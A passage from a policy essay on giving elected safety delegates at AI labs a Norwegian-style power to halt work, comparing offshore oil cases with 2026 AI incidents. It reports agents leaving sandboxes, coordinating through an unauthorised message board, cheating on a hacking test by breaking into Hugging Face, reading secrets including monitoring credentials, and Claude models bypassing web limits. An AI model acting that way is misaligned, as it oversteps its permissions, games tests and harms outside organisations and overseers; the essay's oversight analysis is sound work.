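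Relations between unions and employers changed too, but not clearly for the better. The unions in the working group described cooperation as more fragile than before and said employee representatives had less time for their role. The longest strike on the Norwegian shelf, which lasted almost a year, ended in February 2024. If strong worker representation were the main cause of the improvement since 2018, the unions would probably have reported that representation had grown stronger.

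Comparing Norway with other countries doesn't show whether the power makes offshore work safer either. In data that offshore regulators share through the International Regulators' Forum, Norway ranks among the best on gas leaks and loss of well control. From 2016 to 2024 its offshore industry had 0.003 deaths per million hours worked, against 0.016 in the United States. But Norway's rate reflects a single death, and Canada, Denmark, the Netherlands and New Zealand recorded none. The count evidently leaves out helicopter accidents, since a crash at Turøy in 2016 killed 13 people returning from a Norwegian platform.

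Injury figures are even harder to compare. Denmark reported no serious offshore injuries in 2016 or 2017, but about two less serious ones per million hours, which the working group took as a possible sign of misreporting. The group also cited a 2014 comparison of offshore regulation in Norway, Britain, the United States and Australia. Its concluding chapter warned against ranking the systems, because each country's rules had developed alongside its own technology, politics, industry and culture. The chapter still said that the United States appeared to perform somewhat worse than Norway and Britain.

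### Studies of worker representation and injuries

Research outside the Norwegian oil industry moderately supports the idea that worker representation makes work safer. It provides less evidence about the power to stop work, because researchers have generally studied the overall effect of safety committees or unions.

The best-known British study is *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries* (1995), by Barry Reilly, Pierella Paci and Peter Holl. They used a 1990 survey of manufacturing workplaces and adjusted for differences between them. Workplaces where unions appointed all the employee members of a joint safety committee had on average 5.7 fewer injuries per 1,000 employees than those where management alone decided on safety. But the survey captured each workplace at only one point in time, and companies that already took safety seriously may have been more willing to accept such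 a committee.

Wayne Lewchuk, Leslie Robb and Vivienne Walters (1996) studied injuries in Ontario before and after the province made joint committees compulsory for many workplaces in 1979. Injuries that led to lost working time fell where managers and workers were sympathetic to running safety together, but the committees had much less effect where they were not. The same law gave workers a right to refuse dangerous work, so this study also can't separate the committees' effect from that of the right to refuse.

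The closest evidence comes from American coal mines, where the main national contract of the United Mine Workers gave each mine's safety committee something like a stop-work power. If the committee believed there was an imminent danger and recommended removing everyone from an area, the company had to comply. In *Coal Mine Safety: Do Unions Make a Difference?* (2013), Alison Morantz compared unionised and non-unionised underground mines from 1993 to 2010, adjusting for characteristics such as size. Unionised mines had 14 to 32% fewer traumatic injuries and 29 to 83% fewer deaths.

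Like Norwegian law, that contract lets workers' representatives clear an area against the company's wishes. But union mines also had grievance procedures, better job protection and a union safety staff, any of which might explain the difference. Unions may also have survived at mines that were safer for other reasons. Although union mines had fewer deaths, they reported more injuries in total, probably because their miners were more willing to report minor ones.

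This makes it harder to judge a new delegate role by counting incidents. If an AI lab introduced delegates and reports of agents leaving their sandboxes doubled, its models might have become more dangerous, or its staff might have started reporting incidents they used to ignore. Morantz relied on deaths and traumatic injuries because they are hard to hide, but AI labs have no equally reliable measure yet.

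### Delegates with too little influence

The Ontario result suggests that a legal right achieves little where managers don't want it to work. Norway's regulator has found something similar offshore. Its 2016 review mentioned that contractors' managers or the work team had picked some delegates for a particular job. Some companies held their delegate elections the day before inspectors arrived, or the same morning.

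The delegates Havtil interviewed took part in safety rounds and in checks just before a job began, but few had contributed to their company's safety plans or overall risk assessments. In some companies, the professional safety department had taken over part of their role. A safety department may know more about chemicals or fire protection than a delegate, but it reports to management and has no statutory right to halt work.

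The problems were worse among contractors. One supplier's elected delegate had no delegate role when the company sent him to a customer's site, and couldn't do safety work during working hours, because the customer had paid for a full-time operator. The role also carried little prestige in several companies, which made it hard to recruit new delegates. When the Norwegians met their British counterparts in 2014, they got the impression that the role helped people's careers in Britain.

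Two years after the review, the research institutes IRIS and Fafo confirmed much of this, including the late involvement and the shortage of time and training, in a study for the offshore regulator and the labour inspectorate. According to Havtil's summary, participation also weakened as the chain of contractors lengthened.

Neither source shows that these weaknesses caused accidents. According to the 2016 review, nobody had scientifically investigated their causes and consequences. If delegates have often lacked time, training and early information, the Norwegian record may understate what the power could achieve in better conditions. These shortages could equally mean that such conditions are hard to maintain, even in a country with strong unions and almost 50 years of practice.

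For an AI lab, the finding on contractors may matter most. Labs use outside firms to test models, label data and run data centres. A delegate elected only by the lab's own employees might never hear about a danger that a contractor's engineer had noticed.

### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and exploded. Eleven people died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, both had policies that allowed any worker to stop an unsafe job.

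The crew had several warnings. That evening they tested whether the cement at the bottom of the well was holding back oil and gas. They lowered the pressure in the well and waited to see whether it rose again. The pressure in the drill pipe rose to about 1,400 pounds per square inch, when in a sealed well it should have stayed at zero. A second pipe showed no flow, and the crew accepted a harmless explanation for the high reading. They then kept replacing the heavy drilling fluid, which had been holding the gas down, with lighter seawater.

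The presidential commission that investigated the disaster concluded in 2011 that the crew misread the test and that BP and Transocean gave them no adequate procedure for interpreting it. In an inquiry the same year, the US offshore regulator and the Coast Guard found that the failure to stop work after repeated warnings was one of the contributing causes.

A statutory delegate might have made no difference that evening, because the people on the rig had persuaded themselves that the well was safe, and a delegate could easily have accepted the same explanation. The power would have been more useful to someone who doubted the explanation but was afraid to say so, and there may have been such people on the rig. The commission cited a survey from a few weeks earlier in which 46% of crew members felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

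The rig's injury record did not show the danger of an explosion. On the day it happened, executives from both companies were aboard, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an accident that kept anyone off work. Havtil designed RNNP to use several kinds of indicator because such injuries reflect only a small part of the risk. Delegates may be good at preventing falls and crushed hands but have little effect on the chance of a blowout.

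In 2013 the US offshore regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, made stop-work authority compulsory. Companies must give everyone on an installation the authority to stop, without fear of reprisal, any work that creates an imminent danger. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately. The danger can be to people or, unlike in Norway, to the environment.

But the company decides when work restarts. Work may resume once the person with "ultimate work authority" on the installation decides that the danger is over and records that decision in writing. An American worker can therefore stop work on broader grounds than a Norwegian delegate but has less control over when it resumes, because a manager who disagrees can restart the job without asking the regulator.

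The US Chemical Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, thought this was not enough. In 2016 it recommended a system very close to Norway's, in which elected offshore safety representatives could issue an enforceable stop-work order and call in the regulator if the dispute continued. The 2013 rule created no such representatives.

### Goliat, where the danger was the whole platform

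The Italian company Eni operated the Goliat oil platform in the Barents Sea, with Norway's state-controlled Equinor as its partner. The platform left its South Korean shipyard in February 2015, unfinished and two years late. Norway's Office of the Auditor General (2019), which audits public bodies for parliament, later reconstructed how the regulator had dealt with the platform.

Goliat's delegates objected early, in a written statement that Eni had to attach to its application for consent to use the platform. They warned that too much work remained, that Eni's plans had been unrealistic, and that its system listed some tasks as complete when they weren't. They also complained that Eni had left employees out of decisions.

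They were right about the records. In June 2015, inspectors found that Eni had marked faults in its crane and lifting operations as corrected without correcting them. In September, they found that Eni did not control all ignition sources, meaning equipment that could spark and ignite leaking gas. The regulator received five separate reports of concern about the electrical system before it gave its consent in January 2016. It attached conditions but did not check on board that Eni had met them. Production began in March.

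The delegates did not call for the platform to stay shut. In later interviews, safety representatives, Eni and Equinor all agreed that the consent had been appropriate given what they knew at the time. This makes the decision look less reckless, though the delegates' statement had already described the central problem.

By September 2017, Eni had shut down production for planned maintenance. The regulator audited the platform during the shutdown and again found poor control of ignition sources. Early in October, it received a report that Eni intended to restart despite objections from the platform's safety service, the delegates' organisation. The regulator then prohibited a restart until Eni had reduced the risk and surveyed the electric motors that might ignite gas. Inspectors went aboard in November to check the work, and production resumed on 8 December.

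The auditors' account of Goliat does not mention the delegates using their power to stop work. The senior delegate could have tried, but a faulty motor becomes an immediate danger only when gas reaches it, so Eni could have argued on almost any day that the platform was safe enough. That argument would have been weak, because Goliat had ten gas leaks between May 2015 and the end of 2017. But the delegate would have had to win the dispute while keeping a platform built to produce 100,000 barrels a day shut down.

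Stopping a crane and stopping a platform require different kinds of knowledge. A delegate can see the crane, and a new wind limit may solve the problem. Deciding whether Goliat could restart meant examining hundreds of pieces of equipment and checking whether Eni's records were true. A regulator can demand documents, send electrical specialists and keep a site closed for two months. The delegates helped by telling the regulator where to look and by objecting to the restart.

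The same difference would arise at an AI lab. A delegate could stop one training run after an agent escaped its sandbox. If the lab's method of building sandboxes was faulty, the delegate could stop run after run without finding the cause. An outside authority would have to inspect the method and decide what the lab must change before it trained anything else.

Neither a delegate nor the crew was well placed to see the danger that led to an accident on Songa Endurance, a drilling rig working for Equinor. In October 2016, gas burst out of a well there and threw equipment weighing two to three tonnes across the drill floor. Months earlier, planners had replaced the recommended plugs deep in the well with a set of existing valves, saving about 12 hours. The day before the accident, they made another significant change without involving the rig's senior drilling supervisor. The rig company said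 it had noticed nothing abnormal when it received the drilling programme. Nobody was hurt, but the regulator thought several people could have died in slightly different circumstances.

### What the auditors found about the regulator

When a stop goes to the regulator, its value depends on how well the regulator follows up. The Office of the Auditor General examined cases mainly from 2013 to 2017 and found that supervision in those cases had limited effect on how companies handled safety. Companies did not always correct breaches that inspectors reported, and the regulator relied too heavily on meetings and written assurances to confirm that they had.

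The regulator knew about repeated gas leaks and a large maintenance backlog at Equinor's Mongstad refinery. When it audited maintenance there in 2016, it reviewed the management system but did not check the condition of the plant. Several breaches of the rules contributed to a serious gas leak later that year.

The regulator was also slow to use its stronger powers. It ordered only one suspension of operations in the period, at Goliat, and never imposed a fine. The auditors thought it generally did a good job of following up accidents and reports of concern, which is encouraging if delegates are meant to call it in. It was weak at making sure that companies had done what they promised.

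The responsible minister objected that the auditors had chosen unusually demanding projects that didn't represent the regulator's work as a whole. The auditors replied that they had chosen these projects because the projects needed close attention, and that the regulator had watched them more closely than most. Both are probably right. The cases can't show how often supervision fails, but they show that it can fail for years at sites the regulator knows are troubled.

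Matters have since improved. A 2023 evaluation by the consultancy Safetec found that the regulator, Havtil, had changed its practices and that this had affected the industry. The auditors closed their case the same year. Energidepartementet's working group reported that inspectors now check systematically whether companies have corrected earlier breaches, and that they found far fewer uncorrected breaches in 2025 than in 2019. But the unions in the group complained that the same problems kept recurring within companies and that Havtil had not gone beyond issuing orders.

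The follow-up matters particularly after a delegate's stop, because the delegate loses control of the work once the regulator rules. If Goliat's delegates had halted production in 2016 and the regulator had accepted Eni's written assurance that the electrical faults were fixed, the platform could lawfully have restarted with the faults unrepaired.

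## Whether a delegate could recognise a dangerous training run or release

A delegate has to recognise that something is wrong before any authority can rule on a halt. On an oil platform the delegate can often see the problem, but in an AI lab the signs are mostly text and numbers, such as logs of an agent's actions, test scores, and graphs of how a model's behaviour changed during training. Someone has to read and understand them in time.

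Norway's immediate-danger test covers only present dangers to employees, so it would also exclude most of what a delegate at an AI lab might notice. The test fits some situations worse than others, so an escaped agent, a worrying training run, internal use of a model that may be unsafe, and a public release need to be considered separately.

### An agent outside its test environment

The attack on Hugging Face is the best test case, because OpenAI's technical report from August 2026 gives dates for what staff saw and did:

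| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff knew | What happened to the work |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team had seen an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | It continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of an internal software service | OpenAI took the service offline, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
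| 11–13 July | Nobody had noticed that agents were breaking into Hugging Face | The tests continued |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to connect their agents with the break-in | OpenAI stopped the hacking test |
| 25 July | The investigation was under way | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved |

The agents were looking for answers to the test. They harmed Hugging Face and the owners of a few accounts with other services, so a delegate with the same power as a Norwegian one would have had no grounds to intervene on any of these dates.

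If delegates could stop work on broader grounds, such as a model acting outside its permitted limits, one could have demanded a halt in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in. OpenAI let the work continue (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*).

The delegate might not have known about the message board, though. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who dealt with the July outage were unaware of the board, although another team had seen an agent using it in May. That team's delegate might have heard about it from colleagues, but a delegate on the security side probably wouldn't have.

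The June alert is more awkward for supporters of delegates. The on-call staff knew about the message board by then, looked into the activity and thought the test could go on. To stop the test, a delegate would have had to overrule specialists on their own subject.

Two OpenAI employees warned top executives about security months before the trouble, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Straits Times. Executives told them that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. This is good evidence that staff can recognise a weakness before managers act on it. But a general warning about security doesn't identify which test to stop or when to stop it.

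The repair in early July shows how hard it is to judge whether "other means" have averted a danger. OpenAI removed shared passwords, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and rebuilt the service, but agents were back on the internet about a day after the tests resumed. A delegate who had halted the work on 5 July would probably have accepted the repair, as the company did, and the halt would have achieved little unless the delegate had also insisted on finding out what the agents had been doing.

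Anthropic did not notice its own incidents until it went looking for them. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. In six of those runs, Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious records, but the earliest incidents dated from April, so a delegate would have had nothing to act on for about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed either. A misunderstanding with an outside testing firm had left the test environment connected to the internet, and a delegate inside Anthropic would have had little chance of spotting that.

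Harm can also happen too fast for anyone to stop it. In one of these runs, Claude put harmful software online for about an hour, and 15 real computers ran it.

Automated monitoring is more likely than a delegate to notice an escape. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Under a new rule, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, much as a delegate's halt does. A delegate would be most useful if the people on call ignored the rule, or if a manager pressed them to restart.

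### A training run that hints at a dangerous ability

A new ability endangers nobody while the model has no tools and its weights stay where they are. People outside the company come into danger later, when staff connect the model to other systems, someone steals it or the company releases it. That usually leaves days or weeks to act, so the case does not meet the Norwegian test.

The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was trained in May and June. After the attack, OpenAI searched records of the model's written reasoning and actions, and found that agents had probed forbidden parts of their environment more and more often over one training run. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common. Training had sometimes rewarded the probing, because it helped the agents complete their tasks.

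OpenAI graphed those trends afterwards, with search methods it had improved by studying the incident. A delegate who had such a graph in June would have had a strong reason to demand a halt. People could still have disputed the need for one, because developers sometimes want an agent to find unexpected shortcuts.

Test scores can be just as hard to interpret. The hacking test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly, and some of those may be impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for the answers elsewhere, so a high score could mean that a model had become better at the intended exercise or better at cheating. The distinction may not matter much to a delegate, since a model that can steal answers from another company's servers has also shown a dangerous ability.

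A halt at this stage could prevent nearly all the harm if it covers every copy of the model. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down everything running on the affected family of models, but they later found another checkpoint in use and shut it down on 29 July. A delegate would have to rely on the company's engineers to confirm that a halt was complete.

The delegate would also have to choose carefully what to stop. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic both happened during tests of how well the models could hack. If a delegate halted such a test but let the training continue, the company would end up with a more capable model that it understood less well. It would generally be better to stop the training and move the test to a more secure environment.

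### Internal use of a model that evaluators doubt

A bad internal deployment is likely to harm the company itself first. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in July OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets stored in the company's own systems, including credentials for the tool that was supposed to monitor for attacks. The main model involved was being tested, not working for staff, but a model with an employee's access could cause similar damage and then go on to harm customers or other companies.

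OpenAI never intended to release that model, so a check that applied only before public release would have missed it. Constantin noted that European rules may not cover it either. A delegate would add most to existing safeguards in cases like this, because outsiders can't object to a deployment they don't know about.

A delegate could find out which teams use a model, what tools it has and what the evaluators wrote about it. It would be harder to decide how much weight to give the evaluators' doubts. Anthropic re-created one of its incidents as a simulation and tested two newer models in it. The newer models took harmful actions much less often than the original model, but still at "concerning rates". In every case they first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated, and Anthropic was cautious about what the result implied for real situations.

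Two sensible delegates could read that result differently. One might conclude that the models misbehave only when nothing is at stake. The other could reply that in the real incident, the original model had also wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. The second reading seems more prudent, but it's weak grounds for telling thousands of colleagues to stop using a model.

The harm could come within hours if the model has powerful tools, or over months if it writes flawed code that goes unnoticed. Withdrawing access would prevent only further damage. A less drastic remedy may work too. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the hacking test could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. A delegate could reasonably accept those safeguards instead of a halt, much as an offshore delegate might accept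 a lower wind limit.

### A public release

A release can endanger anyone the model's users can harm. Its risks are the best documented of the four, because the company normally tests the model and writes up the results before launch. A delegate could at least check that the results exist and that someone has answered the evaluators' objections.

Misuse could start within hours of a launch, although a user who got help with something like a biological weapon might need months to act on it. A halt before the launch would prevent this harm for as long as the halt lasted, but it would be less useful if other companies were about to release something similar. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including ones that anyone can download, to match its own models' hacking skills soon.

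Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, has objected to something close to an immediate-danger test for releases. He thought a company post on safety nudged OpenAI towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). The post also discussed the cautious launch of an early model, GPT-2, in 2019, and Brundage accused OpenAI of rewriting that history.

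This objection applies only partly to the Norwegian rule, which relies on the delegate's own judgement. But the rule requires the danger to be immediate, so it would not cover a model that makes fraud or cyberattacks somewhat easier over the following year.

### What could replace the immediate-danger test

Legislators could choose a different ground for a halt. Four candidates stand out:

| Ground for a halt | How a delegate would check it | How a delegate could misuse it | How a company could evade it |
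|---|---|---|---|
| The model crosses a capability threshold | Compare a test result with a level set in advance | Treat a doubtful score as proof | Set the level high, or test the model half-heartedly |
| The company skips an evaluation, or the model fails one | Look for a dated result for each required test | Hold up a launch over a trivial omission | Require few tests, or easy ones |
| The company breaches its published framework | Compare the record of a decision with the text | Seize on a late document | Write vague rules, or change them first |
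| The delegate reasonably believes serious public harm is likely | Weigh all the evidence, with no single document to settle it | Present a political objection as a safety concern | Keep the delegate poorly informed |

Even with a capability threshold, somebody has to declare that the model has crossed it. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that AI safety experts took the attack on Hugging Face as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity. Those experts had a real attack as evidence, but a delegate would usually have only test scores. If the company disputed the scores, the delegate would again be arguing about expert judgement.

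A missing test result is the easiest of these grounds to check, but it would have caused a problem in July 2026. OpenAI rightly blocked its hacking test from running on 20 July, and Anthropic rightly stopped all its cybersecurity tests three days later. Under a strict rule, a delegate could then have halted either company's next release for lack of a hacking test. That is defensible, because perhaps a model shouldn't be released until the company can test it safely. But the rule would also have given both companies a reason to keep a dangerous test running. Counting a failed test as a ground for a halt creates a similar problem, since a company that fears halts will prefer tests its models can pass.

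A company that breaches its own framework can hardly call the rule unreasonable, but it can rewrite the rule, and many framework commitments are open to interpretation. The incident rules that OpenAI is drafting could give the delegate a better basis for stopping work. They will specify which events staff must escalate, such as an attempt to get round a boundary or unauthorised coordination between agents, and who may decide to pause the work. A law could require every lab to publish a list of such events, let the delegate enforce it, and forbid the company to shorten it without outside approval.

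A list of dangers will miss those nobody has thought of, which is the main argument for including reasonable belief in serious public harm as a legal ground. But informed people interpret the same event differently. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Stokel-Walker (2026) quoted the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward, who denied that the agent that broke into Hugging Face had gone rogue. In his view, it did what OpenAI asked by cheating. He may be right, but Hugging Face suffered the same break-in either way. The legal ground should concern what a model did or could do, so that nobody has to settle whether it rebelled.

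The trigger proposed earlier for AI delegates, a model acting outside its permitted limits, has a different weakness, which is that small breaches may be common. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or used link-shortening services to get round limits on its web tool. The company judged that these and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact". Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations.

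That was a proportionate response, and a delegate who had stopped a whole training run over a shortened link would soon have lost the respect of colleagues. The law could let delegates stop more work for more serious breaches. If a model exceeds its limits in a minor way, the delegate could require the company to disconnect the tool concerned. If it enters someone else's system without permission, the delegate could stop every run that uses the same environment. The delegate could act on reasonable belief when a danger is not on any list, but would have to give written reasons.

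### What a mistaken halt costs

Even with well-chosen triggers, delegates will sometimes stop work over nothing. A simple calculation shows how often they could afford to be wrong. A halt is worth its cost if

p × r × L > C

where p is the chance that the danger is real, r is the share of the loss that the halt would avert, L is the loss if nobody acts, and C is the cost of the halt.

Suppose a training run uses 100,000 chips that each cost $2 an hour. Stopping them all for three days would cost 100,000 × $2 × 72 hours = $14.4 million. If the danger would cause $10 billion of damage and the halt would avert half of it, the halt is worthwhile when p, the probability that the danger is real, is above $14.4 million ÷ $5 billion, or about 0.29%. At that threshold, the delegate's halts would break even if one in 347 were justified.

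The answer depends heavily on the size of the loss:

| Loss if nobody acts | Break-even chance that the danger is real |
|---|---|
| $20 million | None, because the halt costs more than it could save |
| $100 million | 29% |
| $1 billion | 2.9% |
| $10 billion | 0.29% |
| $100 billion | 0.029% |

The attack on Hugging Face probably belongs near the top of this table. The agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers and copied four private collections of code, which is serious but far less damaging than a $10 billion disaster. If the damage came to $20 million, halting 100,000 chips for three days would not have been worthwhile, even for a delegate who was certain of the attack.

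Stopping only the hacking test would have been much easier to justify. If the test used 1,000 chips, a three-day halt would have cost $144,000, and the break-even chance would have been about 1.4%. Norway's requirement to halt no more work than necessary therefore makes economic sense in a lab too.

Short halts are also cheap. Halting all 100,000 chips for an hour costs $200,000. If $10 billion is at stake and a halt can prevent half the loss, a delegate who needs that hour to read the logs could justify the halt with a one-in-25,000 chance of danger, as long as the halt continues if the danger is real.

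The timing of a halt affects r. A halt on 27 June might have prevented almost all of the break-in at Hugging Face. By 14 July the agents had already taken the code, so stopping them then would have prevented only what they did next.

### What the calculation leaves out

The $14.4 million covers only idle chips, but a lab that stops may also lose part of its lead over rivals. If a 90-day lead is worth $10 billion to a company and each day is worth the same, losing three days would cost $333 million, about 23 times as much as the chips. With $10 billion at stake on the other side, including this loss raises the break-even chance from 0.29% to about 7%.

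Whether the law should count that loss is debatable. If a competitor catches up, the first company's loss is partly the competitor's gain, and the public is worse off only if the competitor is less careful or less trustworthy. Some delay may even be useful. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggesting after the attack that AI development might have to be paced so that society could adapt. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its part in the attack, it was already tightening controls "at the cost of research velocity", so it evidently thought the controls were worth some lost speed.

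A calculation for a single halt leaves out the harm done by repeated false alarms. If one halt in 347 is justified and each lasts three days, the lab would stand idle for 1,041 days, nearly three years, to catch one real danger. No company would tolerate that, nor would the colleagues who vote for the delegate. Well before then, managers would start treating each halt as a formality, and the authority might approve restarts without looking closely. The justified halt would then avert less of the loss than the calculation assumes.

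A delegate also could not measure p nearly as precisely as the formula suggests. Nobody can tell a 0.1% chance of disaster from a 1% chance by looking at a strange log, yet the two fall on opposite sides of the threshold in the $10 billion example.

The largest disagreement would be over L. Someone who thinks an uncontrolled model could kill everyone, and who values each of 8 billion lives at $10 million, would put the loss at $80 quadrillion. The break-even chance would then be about one in 2.8 billion. No delegate could be confident that the risk of a training run was lower than that, so the formula would justify stopping every run indefinitely. A manager who dismisses that scenario and counts only $100 million of property damage would stop a run only if the chance of that damage were at least 29%. The two could agree about what was in the logs and still disagree about whether to halt the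 run. Legislators could prevent that argument by specifying in advance which events justify a halt, but they would then have to decide how large a disaster to plan for.

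## Whether delegates in an AI lab could be independent and informed

A law can list the events that justify a halt, but a delegate still has to hear about them and be willing to act. Both could be difficult in an AI lab. The warning signs may appear in another team's project, or in the work of AI agents that nobody is watching. A delegate may also be reluctant to call a halt, because many staff own shares in the company and most American employers can dismiss people without giving a reason.

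### Shares and votes

Anthropic floated on the stock market on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. The first day's trading valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Employees who hold shares can now see the value of their holdings every day. If a delegate with $3 million in shares halts the company's main training run and the share price falls by 2%, the delegate loses $60,000, at least for a while. A thousand colleagues with the same holding would lose $60 million in total, and they may all know who called the halt.

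The delegate's own loss on shares is probably the smaller problem. Anthropic's shares stood about 45% above the offer price by 4 December, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), so a 2% fall would be small compared with their normal movements. Owning shares also gives staff a reason to prevent a disaster that would ruin the company, but less reason to care about harm that falls mostly on outsiders, such as fraud that a model makes easier.

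A statute could have the company exchange a delegate's shares at the market price for a fund that tracks the whole stock market, and pay the delegate in cash during the term. This would reduce the risk of insider trading by a delegate who knows that a halt is coming. Simply banning delegates from owning company shares would discourage candidates, because equity can be a large part of a researcher's pay. Even with the exchange, some good candidates would refuse because they could miss out on gains. Anyone who had made the exchange at Anthropic's offer price, for example, would have missed the 45% rise.

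A law cannot determine what the employees who elect delegates want. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, the vast majority of employees threatened to quit unless he came back, as Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* recounts. He returned, and most of the board left. This shows that staff can side with a chief executive against the people who are supposed to restrain him, although it was not a vote on safety.

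More recent evidence suggests a more cautious workforce. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, found that OpenAI employees' political giving had diverged from their leadership's. The fears about unreleased models that Mills reported also suggest caution. But opinion across a company matters less if each team elects its own delegate. A team that has spent six months preparing a training run might choose someone unlikely to stop it. If all technical staff elected a senior delegate who could also halt work, cautious employees on other teams would have some influence over that run.

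### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees who worked on subjects that a delegate would need to understand. The dismissals are the best recent evidence on how a lab might treat an inconvenient delegate.

Tomek Korbak had studied why OpenAI's newest models, the Astra class, had become harder to monitor through their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. He was also the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI had asked to audit the Hugging Face incident. Mikita Balesni worked on the same investigation and on an effort to get several companies to keep their models' reasoning readable. Jasmine Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

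In a September 2026 letter, Senator Blumenthal's office pointed out that OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as "less monitorable" when it launched the model.

OpenAI first explained the dismissals on 1 October, when a spokesperson told CBS News that the company's investigation had confirmed that the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). On 9 October it added that they had broken "clear policies" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out" and said that its work required a high degree of trust (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company has not published the specific violations.

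Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in a letter of 8 October to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required.

OpenAI told Korbak verbally that it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes his account of a meeting with the head of safety, after which a security guard took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. The letter adds that the investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was still developing its policies as the work went on.

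Balesni says he checked with his managers, removed sensitive details before sharing documents, and discussed the work with board members and senior executives. He believes the company fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that IT failed to remove it when she asked. She says she then opened a sensitive message by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

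All three also deny leaking information about Astra's monitorability to a news outlet, and say the resulting article damaged their work. They had heard a rumour about a shared board-level memo, but say nobody at OpenAI raised it with them.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. Wang's version should be the easiest to check, because requests to an IT department normally leave a record. OpenAI may have privacy or legal reasons for its silence, but the silence makes its account hard to test. Both sides could also be partly right, if information left the company outside official procedures that the people involved had reasonably misunderstood.

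OpenAI had made a similar accusation in 2024, when it dismissed the safety researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder. Aschenbrenner says human resources had earlier warned him for sharing a memo about security with the board. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, cautions that this is only Aschenbrenner's side of the story, though OpenAI had not responded after more than a week.

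### What the dismissals would mean for a delegate

None of the three is known to have tried to halt anything, so the case doesn't show how OpenAI would treat someone who did. It is still relevant because a delegate would handle similar information and talk to similar outsiders.

If OpenAI's account is correct, a law must leave companies some way to remove a delegate. A delegate who passed evaluation results to a competitor would be a danger, and complete immunity from dismissal would attract spies to the role. But the company should have to prove the breach to someone independent.

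If the researchers' account is correct, a rule against firing delegates for calling halts would be too weak. The company would cite its confidentiality policy instead, much as Shell gave other grounds for dismissing the delegate at Nyhamna. The law would have to require the company to give written reasons, let the delegate answer them, and get an outside body's approval before the dismissal took effect. In an emergency, the company could suspend the delegate's access, with the delegate kept on full pay and a deputy taking over. Any halt already in force should continue, because otherwise a company could end it by removing the person who called it.

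Neither protection would be enough if the rules were unclear. A delegate might share a log with the regulator in good faith and learn afterwards that the company considered it a breach. The statute should therefore specify what information delegates may share and with whom. Korbak and colleagues similarly asked OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

These protections would be a large change in the US, where employers can usually dismiss someone for any reason the law does not forbid. But legislators do make exceptions, and union contracts often require a good reason for dismissal, so the change would be legally ordinary even if the labs disliked it.

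The protection would also have to cover the delegate's colleagues. After the dismissals, Wang warned that anyone at OpenAI who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". If colleagues believe that, they may stop sharing information with the delegate, who would then learn very little even if protected from dismissal.

### Researchers who are hard to replace

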